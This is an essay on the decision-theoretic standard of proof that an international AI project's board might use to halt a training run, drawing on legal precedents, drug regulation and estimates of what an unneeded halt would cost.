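Continuing would add 3.4 units of expected loss at 1:10, and halting would add 5.6 at 10:1. In general, the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from halting by (F + M)(p − p*). The added loss from the wrong choice therefore grows in proportion to the distance between the board's probability and the halting probability.

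Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, finds the same reversal in preventive detention. At one extreme, a few days' confinement might prevent a murder. If wrongly releasing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly confining them, the court should order confinement at a 9% chance of the crime. At the other extreme, two years' confinement might prevent an assault that leaves its victim mostly unhurt. If wrongful confinement is then ten times as bad as wrongful release, the standard is 91%.

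Knowing the costs can also make a dispute about evidence irrelevant. In the imagined project, the evaluators' estimate is 60% and the developers' is 15%. A halting probability of 15% corresponds to a missed crossing that costs about 5.7 times as much as a false halt. If the true multiple is higher, both estimates call for a halt. A halting probability of 60% corresponds to a false halt that costs 1.5 times as much as a missed crossing. If false halts cost even more than that, both estimates call for continuing. It matters which group is right only between those two ratios, so a board that began with the costs might not need to resolve the scientific question before voting.

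### The value of correct outcomes

Several critics have objected that Kaplan's rule considers only mistaken verdicts. People also care about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (2009), Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders argued that a standard has to take account of all four outcomes, and that there is no theoretical basis for the common belief that every plausible way of valuing them will produce a very high standard.

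The values assigned to correct outcomes can change the standard a great deal. According to Jellema, Laudan and Saunders collected proposals that all made a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal but valued the correct verdicts differently. The resulting standards ranged from 55% to 95%. One proposal, by Erik Lillquist, gave a correct acquittal a value of 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. These values give a standard of 83%, compared with 91% when both correct verdicts are valued at 0.

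*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) sets out the version with four outcomes. The judge or jury gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and places the others in between. In Tribe's example, a correct conviction is worth 1, a correct acquittal 2/3, a false acquittal 1/2 and a false conviction 0. If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty, convicting has an expected value of p and acquitting has an expected value of p/2 + 2(1 − p)/3. Convicting is better when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

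The four values affect the result only through two differences. One is how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict one, here 2/3. The other is how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit one, here 1/2. Putting 2/3 for F and 1/2 for M into the original formula gives 4/7 again. For a training halt:

F = loss from a false halt − loss from a correct continuation

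M = loss from a missed crossing − loss from a correct halt

The shorter formula is complete as long as F and M are differences of this kind. Tribe's footnotes show that Kaplan's two quantities were already such differences, so the objection applies mainly to people who use the formula by judging how bad each error is in isolation and dividing one answer by the other.

Blackstone's ratio encourages that kind of carelessness. Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's values leaves the standard at 83%, but it changes the values of the two errors from −1 and −10 to −11 and −20, so their ratio is no longer ten to one. If a government announced that "a missed crossing is a hundred times worse than a false halt", the drafters would still need to know what outcome each error was being compared with.

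Even careful accounting of these harms can go wrong. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Laudan 2018) measures harm in serious crimes. Laudan estimates that a serial offender who is wrongly acquitted will commit about 1.2 such crimes during the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He puts the harm of a false conviction at 2.2, counting 1 for the innocent prisoner and 1.2 for the crimes the real culprit commits while free. The formula gives a standard of 2.2/(2.2 + 1.2), or 65%, which Laudan matches to clear and convincing evidence. First-time offenders reoffend about a third as often, so their standard is 85%, which he considers close enough to proof beyond a reasonable doubt to keep the existing rule for them.

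But the real culprit is also free after a correct acquittal. Unless that acquittal leads the police to catch him, his 1.2 crimes occur under either verdict and should be left out of F. The loss from a false conviction is then 1 rather than 2.2, and the standard for serial offenders falls from 65% to 45%. The right standard is presumably between the two, since the police sometimes reopen a case. A joint project would make the same mistake if it counted a rival's whole lead as a loss from a false halt when the rival would have gained part of that lead anyway.

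Drafters can also count the same benefit twice. If a harmless model would bring $200 million in medical benefits, they can record this as a gain from a correct continuation or as a loss from a false halt. Either way, F rises by $200 million. If they record it as both, F rises by $400 million and the standard comes out too high.

### Measures short of a halt

A court generally has to choose between two verdicts, and usually cannot hold someone partly liable in proportion to the probability that they are responsible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* (2012), a set of lecture notes on Kaplan, lists this among the reasons for concern about applying decision theory to trials. A board can also take measures short of a halt, and minimizing expected loss gives each measure its own standard of proof.

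If a halt costs $300 million and would avert $1 billion in harm, the standard is 30% when the only choices are continuing and halting. The project may also be able to restrict access to the model, which would cost $50 million and avert $400 million of the harm. If p is the probability of a crossing, the expected losses in millions of dollars are 1,000p for continuing, 50 + 600p for restricting access and 300 for halting. Restricting access is better than continuing when p is above 12.5%, and halting is better than restricting access when p is above about 42%.

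The extra option therefore lowers the probability at which the board should act and raises the probability at which it should halt training. Each standard equals the extra cost of the stronger measure divided by the extra harm it averts, which is 50/400 for the first step and 250/600 for the second. A charter that lists several measures but gives a percentage only for a halt omits the standard that the board will reach first. Its percentage for a halt may also be too low if the drafters calculated it by comparing a halt with doing nothing.

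### What the rule takes for granted

If F and M are sums of money, the rule assumes that the board is risk-neutral, so it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many governments would consider the 1% chance worse, particularly if they could absorb the smaller loss but might not recover from the larger. They can still use the formula if they give large losses extra weight when calculating M. When F is a tenth of M, doubling the weight of a missed crossing lowers the halting probability from 9.1% to 4.8%.

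Tribe describes a standard way to find such weights, which is to ask people to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. A minister could choose between a guaranteed false halt and a lottery that results in either a missed crossing or a correct continuation. If the minister has no preference when the chance of a missed crossing is 5%, then a false halt is 5% as bad as a missed crossing, counting a correct continuation as zero. This ratio is H/D, so 5% is also the minister's halting probability, as long as needed and unneeded halts are equally bad. The choice is the board's own decision in another form, but the minister can make it before there is a particular model, or a particular company's money, to think about.

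The derivation also treats each decision as if it stood alone. Repetition alone is not a problem, because Page shows that the standard with the lowest expected loss in one case is also the best policy for a series of similar cases. But the derivation doesn't account for people changing their behaviour because of the standard. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should have to be when a legal system wants to deter harmful acts without discouraging useful ones, and finds that the answer depends on factors almost entirely different from those behind the traditional standards. Developers who know that the board will halt at 5% may take more care to keep dangerous material out of the training data, a benefit the formula omits. They may also abandon promising work or avoid tests whose results could alarm the board. A charter can limit the avoidance of tests by making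 them compulsory, but it cannot easily stop developers from becoming too cautious.

F and M might also vary with the evidence. Tribe argues that convicting an innocent person who had seemed only slightly more likely guilty than not is worse than convicting one whose guilt had seemed virtually certain. If the costs depend on the probability in this way, there may be no single cut-off. For a halt, the most likely connection is that M rises with p, because models far beyond the capability threshold produce clearer test results than models just past it. As p rises, the expected loss from continuing then climbs faster than it would with a fixed M, while the expected loss from halting still falls. The two losses are therefore equal at only one value of p, and the charter can keep a single percentage, provided that the drafters calculate it with the value of M that applies when the evidence is doubtful.

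The hardest assumption for a joint project to satisfy is that everyone's losses fit on one scale. Jellema reports a study by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, who asked about the use of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. By Kaplan's formula, the patients' answer implies a standard of 99% and the psychiatrists' a standard of 12.5%. Member states could differ for similar reasons. A government whose companies are building the model would bear most of the loss from a false halt, while one with weak hospitals and no AI industry would mainly fear a missed crossing.

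Jellema concludes that surveys will not reveal a social consensus about such values, because none exists, and suggests that drafters work towards one. They would propose values for the outcomes, calculate the standard those values imply, and revise the values if the standard is unreasonable. In Jellema's worked example, the first set of values implied that a court should detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years once the chance of another violent crime reached 10%. That threshold seemed far too low, and revised values raised it to about 52%.

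People who already know what answer they want can always find costs that produce it. Jellema, however, had an independent reason for the revision. The first calculation borrowed its ten-to-one ratio from a remark about holding people for three days to prevent a killing, but the measure in question was much longer and would often prevent something less serious. Drafters could likewise require anyone who wants a different percentage to identify which cost is wrong and why.

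They should do this before the project faces a disputed model. Tribe warned that a juror who hopes the defendant is guilty may let that hope affect both how they read the evidence and which standard they choose, so he thought lawmakers should set the standard in advance. Board members whose governments have spent billions on a training run would face the same temptation. If the charter had already fixed the ratio, they could argue only about the probability.

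## How courts and safety regulators set the standard when stakes are high

Courts and safety regulators offer drafters precedents that seem to conflict. Courts demand stronger proof as an accusation becomes more serious, while safety regulators act on weaker proof as a hazard becomes more serious. Since either side could truthfully say that the stakes are high, a state that wants to keep training could cite the courts, and a state that fears the model could cite the regulators.

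### Stronger proof for graver accusations

In *Addington v. Texas*, a mother asked a court to commit her son to a state mental hospital indefinitely. The son conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. One Texas appeals court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a higher one thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The US Supreme Court required at least clear and convincing evidence. It reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, who share it about equally in an ordinary dispute about money. A person facing confinement should bear less of that risk, because a mistake would harm that person far more than the state.

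The Court did not require the criminal standard, for several reasons. Commitment is not a punishment, and doctors and relatives continue to observe the patient, so they may notice and correct a mistake. Releasing someone who needs treatment also harms that person. In the halting formula, the chance of correction lowers F and the harm of a mistaken release raises M.

The Court also worried that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for a state ever to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Evaluators of AI models could make the same complaint, but it is a weaker argument. If confining a harmless person were nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a court should release anyone whose chance of being dangerous was only 70%, even if psychiatrists could never be more certain than that. An unreachable standard is a problem only if the costs of the two errors justify acting on less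 certainty, and then the standard would be too high even if it could be met.

In 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted a preponderance of the evidence as the standard for committing people acquitted of crimes by reason of insanity. The Court saw less risk that the government would confine them for mere eccentricity, and a hearing within 50 days gave those who had recovered a prompt chance of release. An early hearing shortens a mistaken confinement, so it lowers F and justifies a lower standard. But the smaller risk of error makes dangerousness more probable, so it should count as evidence and not change the standard.

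Hazel, in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, finds that American courts often raise the standard of proof in civil cases when wrongly finding liability does more harm than wrongly refusing to find it, as in deportation and defamation cases.

International courts can be stricter still. Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide during the Bosnian war of the 1990s. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), claims this grave against a state need evidence that is "fully conclusive". The court found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia. But genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and the court found that intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. A pattern of atrocities would have proved a wider intent only if there had been no other plausible explanation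 for it. Even for Srebrenica, the court was not satisfied that Serbia had directed the killing or known of the decision when Bosnian Serb commanders made it.

Under a test this strict, the imagined joint project would almost never halt. Good results on the laboratory-planning problems could reflect memorised papers rather than a crossing, so the run would continue even if the board thought memorisation unlikely.

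### Weaker proof for graver hazards

As late as 1976, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA found a "significant risk of harm", especially to children in cities, and ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years. The agency's evidence was incomplete because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes.

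In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable, before regulating. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. The probability needed to justify regulation is therefore "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

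The halting probability H/D follows the same rule. For a given cost of halting, doubling the harm that a halt would avert halves the standard. The court's sentence mentions only the harm, but the court addressed the cost of acting elsewhere in the ruling. Under another part of the Act, once the agency listed a pollutant as having an "adverse effect" on health, it had to issue national air-quality standards. States then had to meet the health-based standards on a fixed timetable, with cost a secondary concern. The D.C. Circuit thought it reasonable for Congress to require proof of actual harm before such a disruptive process began, so the same statute required firmer evidence for the more expensive measure.

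In *Ethyl*, the judges asked only whether the agency had a rational basis for its decision, which is a less demanding test than whether they would have made the same decision themselves. The ruling does not express the standard of proof as a percentage.

The *Reserve Mining* litigation shows how the same evidence can justify one measure but not another. Reserve's iron-ore plant in Minnesota discharged 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos. Workers who inhale asbestos have higher rates of cancer, but the evidence that swallowing it causes cancer was inconclusive. After 139 days of trial, a district court ordered the discharges to stop at once, which would have closed the plant.

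In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bright (1975) wrote for the appeals court, which kept the order against Reserve but changed its terms. Nobody had shown that the waste had harmed public health, and the link to cancer rested on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". The court considered this evidence enough to require a cleanup but not to close the plant immediately. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land or shut down, but required it to act sooner on its air emissions, which seemed the greater threat.

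Reserve Mining had proposed spending about $243 million to move its waste disposal onto land and reduce air pollution. According to *Compromise on Taconite*, in Resources, its plant produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, so if the waste had turned out to be harmless, closing the plant immediately would have been a far more damaging mistake than spending that money.

### Why one formula gives both results

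Greater severity lowers the standard of proof for regulating a hazard but raises it for upholding an accusation. Removing lead from gasoline costs the same however poisonous lead is, so a worse hazard raises the cost of a miss (M) without changing the cost of a false alarm (F). If F is 10 and M rises from 10 to 90, the standard falls from 50% to 10%. A graver accusation brings heavier punishment and deeper disgrace, which raise F. If M is 10 and F rises from 10 to 90, the standard rises from 50% to 90%.

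M also rises with the gravity of an accusation, because freeing a murderer is worse than freeing a shoplifter. The courts' practice therefore fits the formula only if F rises faster than M. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, points out that it may not, because every legal system caps its punishments. Someone who bombs a crowded square may get the same sentence as someone who kills a few people. Once punishment reaches the cap, F stays the same while M keeps growing, so the formula gives a lower standard for terrorism than for less harmful crimes. Ross finds this result unpalatable and rejects the formula for criminal trials.

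The Bosnian genocide case used one standard for when a state must act and another for proving that it failed to. The International Court of Justice cleared Serbia of committing genocide but held that it had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The authorities in Belgrade had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs. They may not have known for certain that genocide was coming, but they could hardly have been unaware of the "serious risk" once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy Srebrenica. That risk was enough to oblige them to use their influence, but the court needed a high level of certainty before ruling that they had not used it.

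The consequences explain the difference in standards. Pressing an ally to hold back would have done Belgrade little harm compared with thousands of deaths, so a serious risk was enough to require it. A finding of genocide needed stronger proof because a mistaken one would disgrace a country for generations, and a judgment 12 years later could no longer save anyone at Srebrenica.

### Preliminary injunctions

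The closest judicial precedent for the halting rule comes from a commercial dispute. A supplier ended its contract with a distributor, who sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. A judge who considers such an order is in much the same position as a board in the middle of a training run, because waiting for the full evidence also has a cost. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, set out when a judge should grant the order:

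P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff is in the right. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Rearranging gives P > Hd/(Hp + Hd), which is the halting probability with Hd in place of F and Hp in place of M. If a wrongful refusal would cost the plaintiff $9 million and a wrongful order would cost the defendant $1 million, the judge should grant the order if P is above 10%.

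Posner's formula counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that the final judgment cannot put right. A board considering a two-week pause should similarly count only losses that it cannot recover later. Suppose the pause would cost $15 million in idle chips and delay, while continuing for those two weeks after a crossing would create an expected loss of $150 million, mainly because someone might steal the model. The standard for the pause is then a 10% probability (15/150) that a crossing has occurred, even if ending the run for good would need much stronger evidence.

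The analogy fails in one respect. A defendant who has broken a contract has no right to the profits that an injunction takes away, so a judge can ignore them. A correct halt still costs the project money, and the board has to subtract that cost when it calculates M.

### Drug trials

Drug regulators face a similar choice, though for them acting means allowing a product onto the market. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strong the evidence for a new drug should be, given the severity of the disease. They adjusted the significance level, which is the chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial and is conventionally set at 2.5%.

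Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. A trial's significance level is the chance it allows of approving a useless drug. Isakov and her co-authors estimated both harms from data on the burden of each disease and looked for the significance level with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few effective treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional level was too lenient.

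Drafters cannot copy these figures into a charter, because a significance level of 25% means that a quarter of useless drugs would pass. It does not give the share of passing drugs that are useless. But evaluators can use the same method to set the pass mark for each test. They should tolerate more false alarms when testing whether a model can help with biological weapons than when testing for a less harmful ability, if halting costs the same in both cases.

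### Sanctions for future crimes

Preventive sanctions restrict people because of what they might do. Like pretrial detention, they have no agreed standard of proof. Jellema notes that some scholars favour a low standard for these sanctions because they think it is worse to leave a dangerous person free to commit a crime than to restrain a harmless one.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what must be proved in court. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin breaks risk down into the probability of a particular type of offence, within a specific period, if nobody intervenes. Capability thresholds need similar detail. "Can guide a novice to a biological weapon" does not specify how often the model must succeed, how long the novice has or what other help is available. Once the charter specifies these details, though, a crossing is easier to judge than a future crime because it is a fact about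 the model as it is now. Predictions about what people will do with the model affect only M.

Some legal systems also require a court to be confident in its estimate of the risk. A charter should not copy this requirement, because it would raise the standard without changing the number in the charter. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that the right probability of a crossing is 5% or 45%. Its overall probability is 25%, so it should halt if the standard is 20%. If the charter also required 90% confidence that the probability exceeded 20%, the run would continue, because the board is only 50% confident of that.

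### Whether a halt is a penalty or a precaution

A state whose companies are building the model has good reasons to regard a halt as a penalty. The state would bear much of the cost, and outsiders might conclude that its engineers had been careless. Hazel lists four signs that a mistaken finding of liability is especially damaging: it threatens an important right, does serious and permanent harm, revokes a right already granted, or leaves a stigma. A halt withdraws permission to train, may leave a stigma, and could do permanent harm if a rival gains a lasting lead. A high standard of proof would also protect the state from other members who might vote for a halt to hold it back.

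The International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence even though it said that states' obligations under the Genocide Convention are not criminal. A halt to AI training is not a criminal sentence either, but that alone does not rule out such a high standard of proof.

The better argument for calling a halt a precaution is that developers can follow every rule and still train a model that reaches the threshold. The EPA did not have to show that the lead manufacturers had done anything wrong, only that their product was dangerous. A halt can also end once tests rule out the danger or new safeguards remove it, whereas a punishment normally runs its course. The member states accepted the possibility of a halt when they signed the charter.

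This argument is convincing for the halt itself, but calling it a precaution does not by itself make F small. Committing someone to a hospital is not a punishment either, yet the Supreme Court required more than a preponderance of the evidence because confinement is a heavy burden. For a purely precautionary halt, F consists of wasted computing, delay and lost benefits, while a halt that is also a penalty adds the disgrace of a wrongly accused state and any fine or loss of voting rights.

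These additions can change the standard considerably. If a halt costs $300 million and would avert $5 billion in harm, the standard is 6%. If the charter also penalizes the state that led the training, and a mistaken penalty would cost that state another $1.2 billion, F rises to $1.5 billion. If members do not count a deserved penalty as a loss, M stays at $4.7 billion and the standard rises to 24%. If they count the penalty as a loss even when it is deserved, the standard is 30%. In either case, the project would continue some runs it should have halted, only because the charter tied halting to blame.

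Penalties might also make members reluctant to vote for a halt. Ross cites a study by Bindler and Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 historical criminal cases, in which conviction rates for the same crimes rose markedly after the death penalty and penal transportation were abolished. Jurors may have demanded less proof once the punishments were milder, or they may have acquitted defendants earlier in protest at the harsher ones. Board members who have to work with the accused state afterwards could react in either way.

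A charter can avoid these problems by letting the board halt a run without finding anyone at fault. If members suspect that a state hid test results or broke the rules, a separate inquiry can examine that state's conduct under a much higher standard of proof while the run is paused.

### The objection that blame requires belief

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to base a standard of proof on costs, as the formula does. Ross argues that a guilty verdict signals to the community that it may blame someone, and that blame requires belief rather than a probability. If a babysitter reports that one of two children drew on the wall, a parent does not half-blame each child. A verdict should also settle guilt for everyone else. The evidence must therefore be strong enough for a reasonable observer to believe that the defendant is guilty.

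Ross still allows the standard to vary above that minimum. Courts should require more evidence when the punishment is severe, because a mistake would do more harm to the accused. But they should not accept less evidence on the grounds that the defendant might be dangerous. That danger is a reason to look at the evidence again, but blaming the defendant is still unfair if the evidence is too weak.

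This objection does not apply to halting training without blaming anyone. Ross accepts that people may take precautions against a danger they do not believe in outright, and calls this hedging. A board that halts training at a 10% chance of a crossing is hedging. It can say openly that the model is probably below the threshold, and evaluators can continue testing. The objection does apply to a finding that a state broke the rules, which is another reason to separate that finding from the decision to halt.

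A broader version of the objection is that it is wrong to impose heavy burdens on innocent people because of a small risk, even without blaming them. This is a strong objection to locking someone up at a 10% chance of a crime, but a much weaker one to a halt, which leaves everyone free and mainly burdens governments and companies that agreed to the rule. A halt also burdens some people who never agreed, such as patients waiting for a treatment that the model might have helped to find. But a missed crossing would also put many people who never agreed at risk, so consent is not a reason to prefer either error.

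Ross acknowledges that hedging can still be unfair when the same people keep bearing the burden. If one member state trains most of the large models, repeated precautionary halts could cost it far more than the others, even if the evidence justified every halt. The members could share the cost through a common fund. This would not reduce the total loss from a false halt, but it would give that state less reason to resist a low standard of proof.

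## What an unneeded halt costs

The members need to know how large F, the cost of a false halt, is, whether they pay it from a common fund or leave it to the state that trained the model. F has five main parts: wasted computing and staff time, delayed benefits, a lead lost to rivals outside the project, the difficulty of starting again, and damage to the agreement itself. Recent cases and models give rough figures for the first three. Estimates of the last two rest mostly on argument, though these could be the largest parts.

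### Anthropic's two delays

To improve security and alignment, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the first main stage of training, will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Amodei's announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The security work should keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz reports that the company is also trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research on making future models more capable.

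Both measures were deliberate pacing, not false halts. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic was not acting on a claim that a model had crossed a threshold, so no such claim could turn out wrong. The delays still help with estimating F, because lost time costs money whatever the reason. A sudden halt probably costs more than a planned delay of the same length, since managers who plan a delay can find other work for the chips and staff. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay cost it very little.

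Estimates of the effect of a six-week delay differ widely but are compatible, because one concerns the gap between companies and the other concerns the progress of the whole field. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining waits, so the field loses much less than six weeks of progress.

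The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect in the same model, if Anthropic keeps it in place as AI takes over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new frontier model and slows work on the next one.

F therefore depends on both what stops and for how long. If useful abilities arrive at the same rate as dangerous ones, a false halt that stops one run for six weeks might delay the benefits by a few days. A halt that also stops the project's research would delay them by much more.

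### Computing and staff

A halted project can use its chips for something else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. In the main scenario, half goes to stronger models, 5% to safety, and the rest to customers. A halt frees the half used for stronger models for the other two uses, so it wastes only the difference between what the chips would have produced in training and what they produce instead. If a project pays $1 million a day for its training chips and can get $700,000 worth of other work out of them, a 14-day halt wastes $4.2 million rather than $14 million. A joint project with no customers and no safety experiments ready to run would waste the full $14 million.

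Growth in computing power also makes it easier to resume after a halt. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much as it would have had if it had started on time. It can then follow its original development path, a year behind schedule, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose if a laboratory temporarily put all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. They lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service with 7.5 months of safety research, which is the cheapest version at Gan's central estimate of how productive that research is. In a much stricter version, which gives customers nothing for the first two years, they lose 13%. The percentages are low because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value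 comes in the later years. Customers would lose less at first if a halt left their share of the chips alone, but they would still wait longer for better models.

Staff can change tasks too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a company moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. This keeps the team together, which matters more the longer the halt lasts. A project can hold on to idle specialists for two weeks, but after a year many would be working for its rivals.

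### Delayed benefits

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts these deaths as part of the harm of not having advanced AI. A false halt is responsible only for the deaths that the model would have prevented during the days its benefits are delayed. If the model would eventually prevent one death in a thousand, each day of delay leads to 170 deaths. A 14-day halt then leads to 2,380 deaths if it delays the benefits by 14 days, and 170 if it delays them by one day.

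*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a more careful method to value a one-year pause in all science. Research takes years to reach patients, so a pause harms nobody until some later date. From then on, people already alive have a slightly worse chance of survival, and people born later live their whole lives with medicine a little behind where it would have been. Drafters could add up the same losses for a shorter pause, but they would have to guess how much of medical progress depends on the project's model.

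Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

The halting formula gives the same figure. Never launching a safe system deprives each person of 1,360 years of life (F), and launching a fatal one deprives each person of 40 (M), so p* is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. But this is the standard for a permanent halt. Suppose instead that a one-year halt were certain to make a fatal system safe. With Bostrom's life expectancies and a constant annual risk of death, a year's delay reduces expected life by about 34 years, because some people die before the launch. A missed crossing loses the other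 1,366 of the 1,400 years, so p* falls to about 2.4%. The value Bostrom places on superintelligence therefore supports a very high standard only if the halt is permanent.

In his fuller model, safety can improve over time, and the best delay is usually a few years at most. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is very close, then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

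Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this view is correct, but considers it one possible part of a more complex view. People who share this premise can still reject his conclusion. *Full speed ahead*, a reply by a 58-year-old who fears dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

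### The lead over rivals

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gan, drawing on the AI Futures Project, puts the lead at 4 to 8 months but says the rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up may take longer than the lead suggests because a rival partly depends on the leader's progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

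If a rival needs a year to catch up, a 14-day halt uses up about 4% of the project's lead and a six-week halt about 12%. F doesn't have to rise in proportion. It could rise slowly for months and then jump, because a project may be no worse off after losing a tenth of its lead but may have to match a rival's pace once the lead is gone. F also depends on who belongs to the project, because a lead matters less if the closest rivals are members.

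Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, weighs this risk against the case for slowing down. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries about giving ground to authoritarian governments, concentrating power in whoever controls AI, and delaying its benefits. Another worry is an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a halt and then reaches a society that has had no time to adapt. Carlsmith still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would use a good deal of restraint, and that governments should at least build the ability to stop if stronger evidence shows they need to.

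Only some of these costs belong in F. If putting AI development under one international body concentrates power, it does so from the day the project opens, whether or not the board ever halts a run, so that cost doesn't belong in F. An overhang does, but a two-week halt would add very little overhang.

### Whether training would restart

The sharpest disagreement about F is over whether a halt would end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. On this account, steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, and is hard to revive once it stops. A pause would therefore probably mean an AI winter, a long period in which funding dries up, leaving only slow hardware improvements to drive progress.

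Governments can also keep a ban in place out of habit or public feeling. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. Governments may never lift either ban, and the essay argues that there is a considerable chance an AI pause would also last indefinitely.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) takes the opposite view, that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" beside those of too little. Grace thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to someone on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again, but admits that the disagreement seems so strange that this reasoning may be missing something.

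Grace is more convincing about short halts. Kahn (2026) noted in August, in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of November, Amodei was still describing a close race. Cloning is also a poor comparison, since far less money depended on it. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its investors will press for training to resume. A halt of a year or more across the whole industry is harder to judge, because no recent case resembles it and investors might well move their money elsewhere. The board of a joint project would normally stop only one run, which is much less likely to frighten investors.

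The charter can make a restart more likely. In Irving's version of a pause, a company announces from the start that it will resume training if others do not follow. A joint project could similarly let every halt expire on a fixed date unless the board votes to extend it. Members who wanted a permanent ban would then have to win that vote repeatedly, instead of blocking a vote to restart.

### Damage to the agreement

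A false halt may also make members less willing to halt again. *AI pause the case for ASAP* describes the worry that there will be only a few chances to pause and that an unneeded pause uses one up. The public may also turn against AI safety work in general if disaster doesn't seem to have been close. The essay disputes this worry and argues that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing again. It adds that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time.

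Both effects seem likely in a joint project. The first halt would show that the procedure works and that training resumes afterwards, which should reassure nervous members. Repeated false alarms would wear out their patience, and a state that left the project would take its chips and engineers with it.

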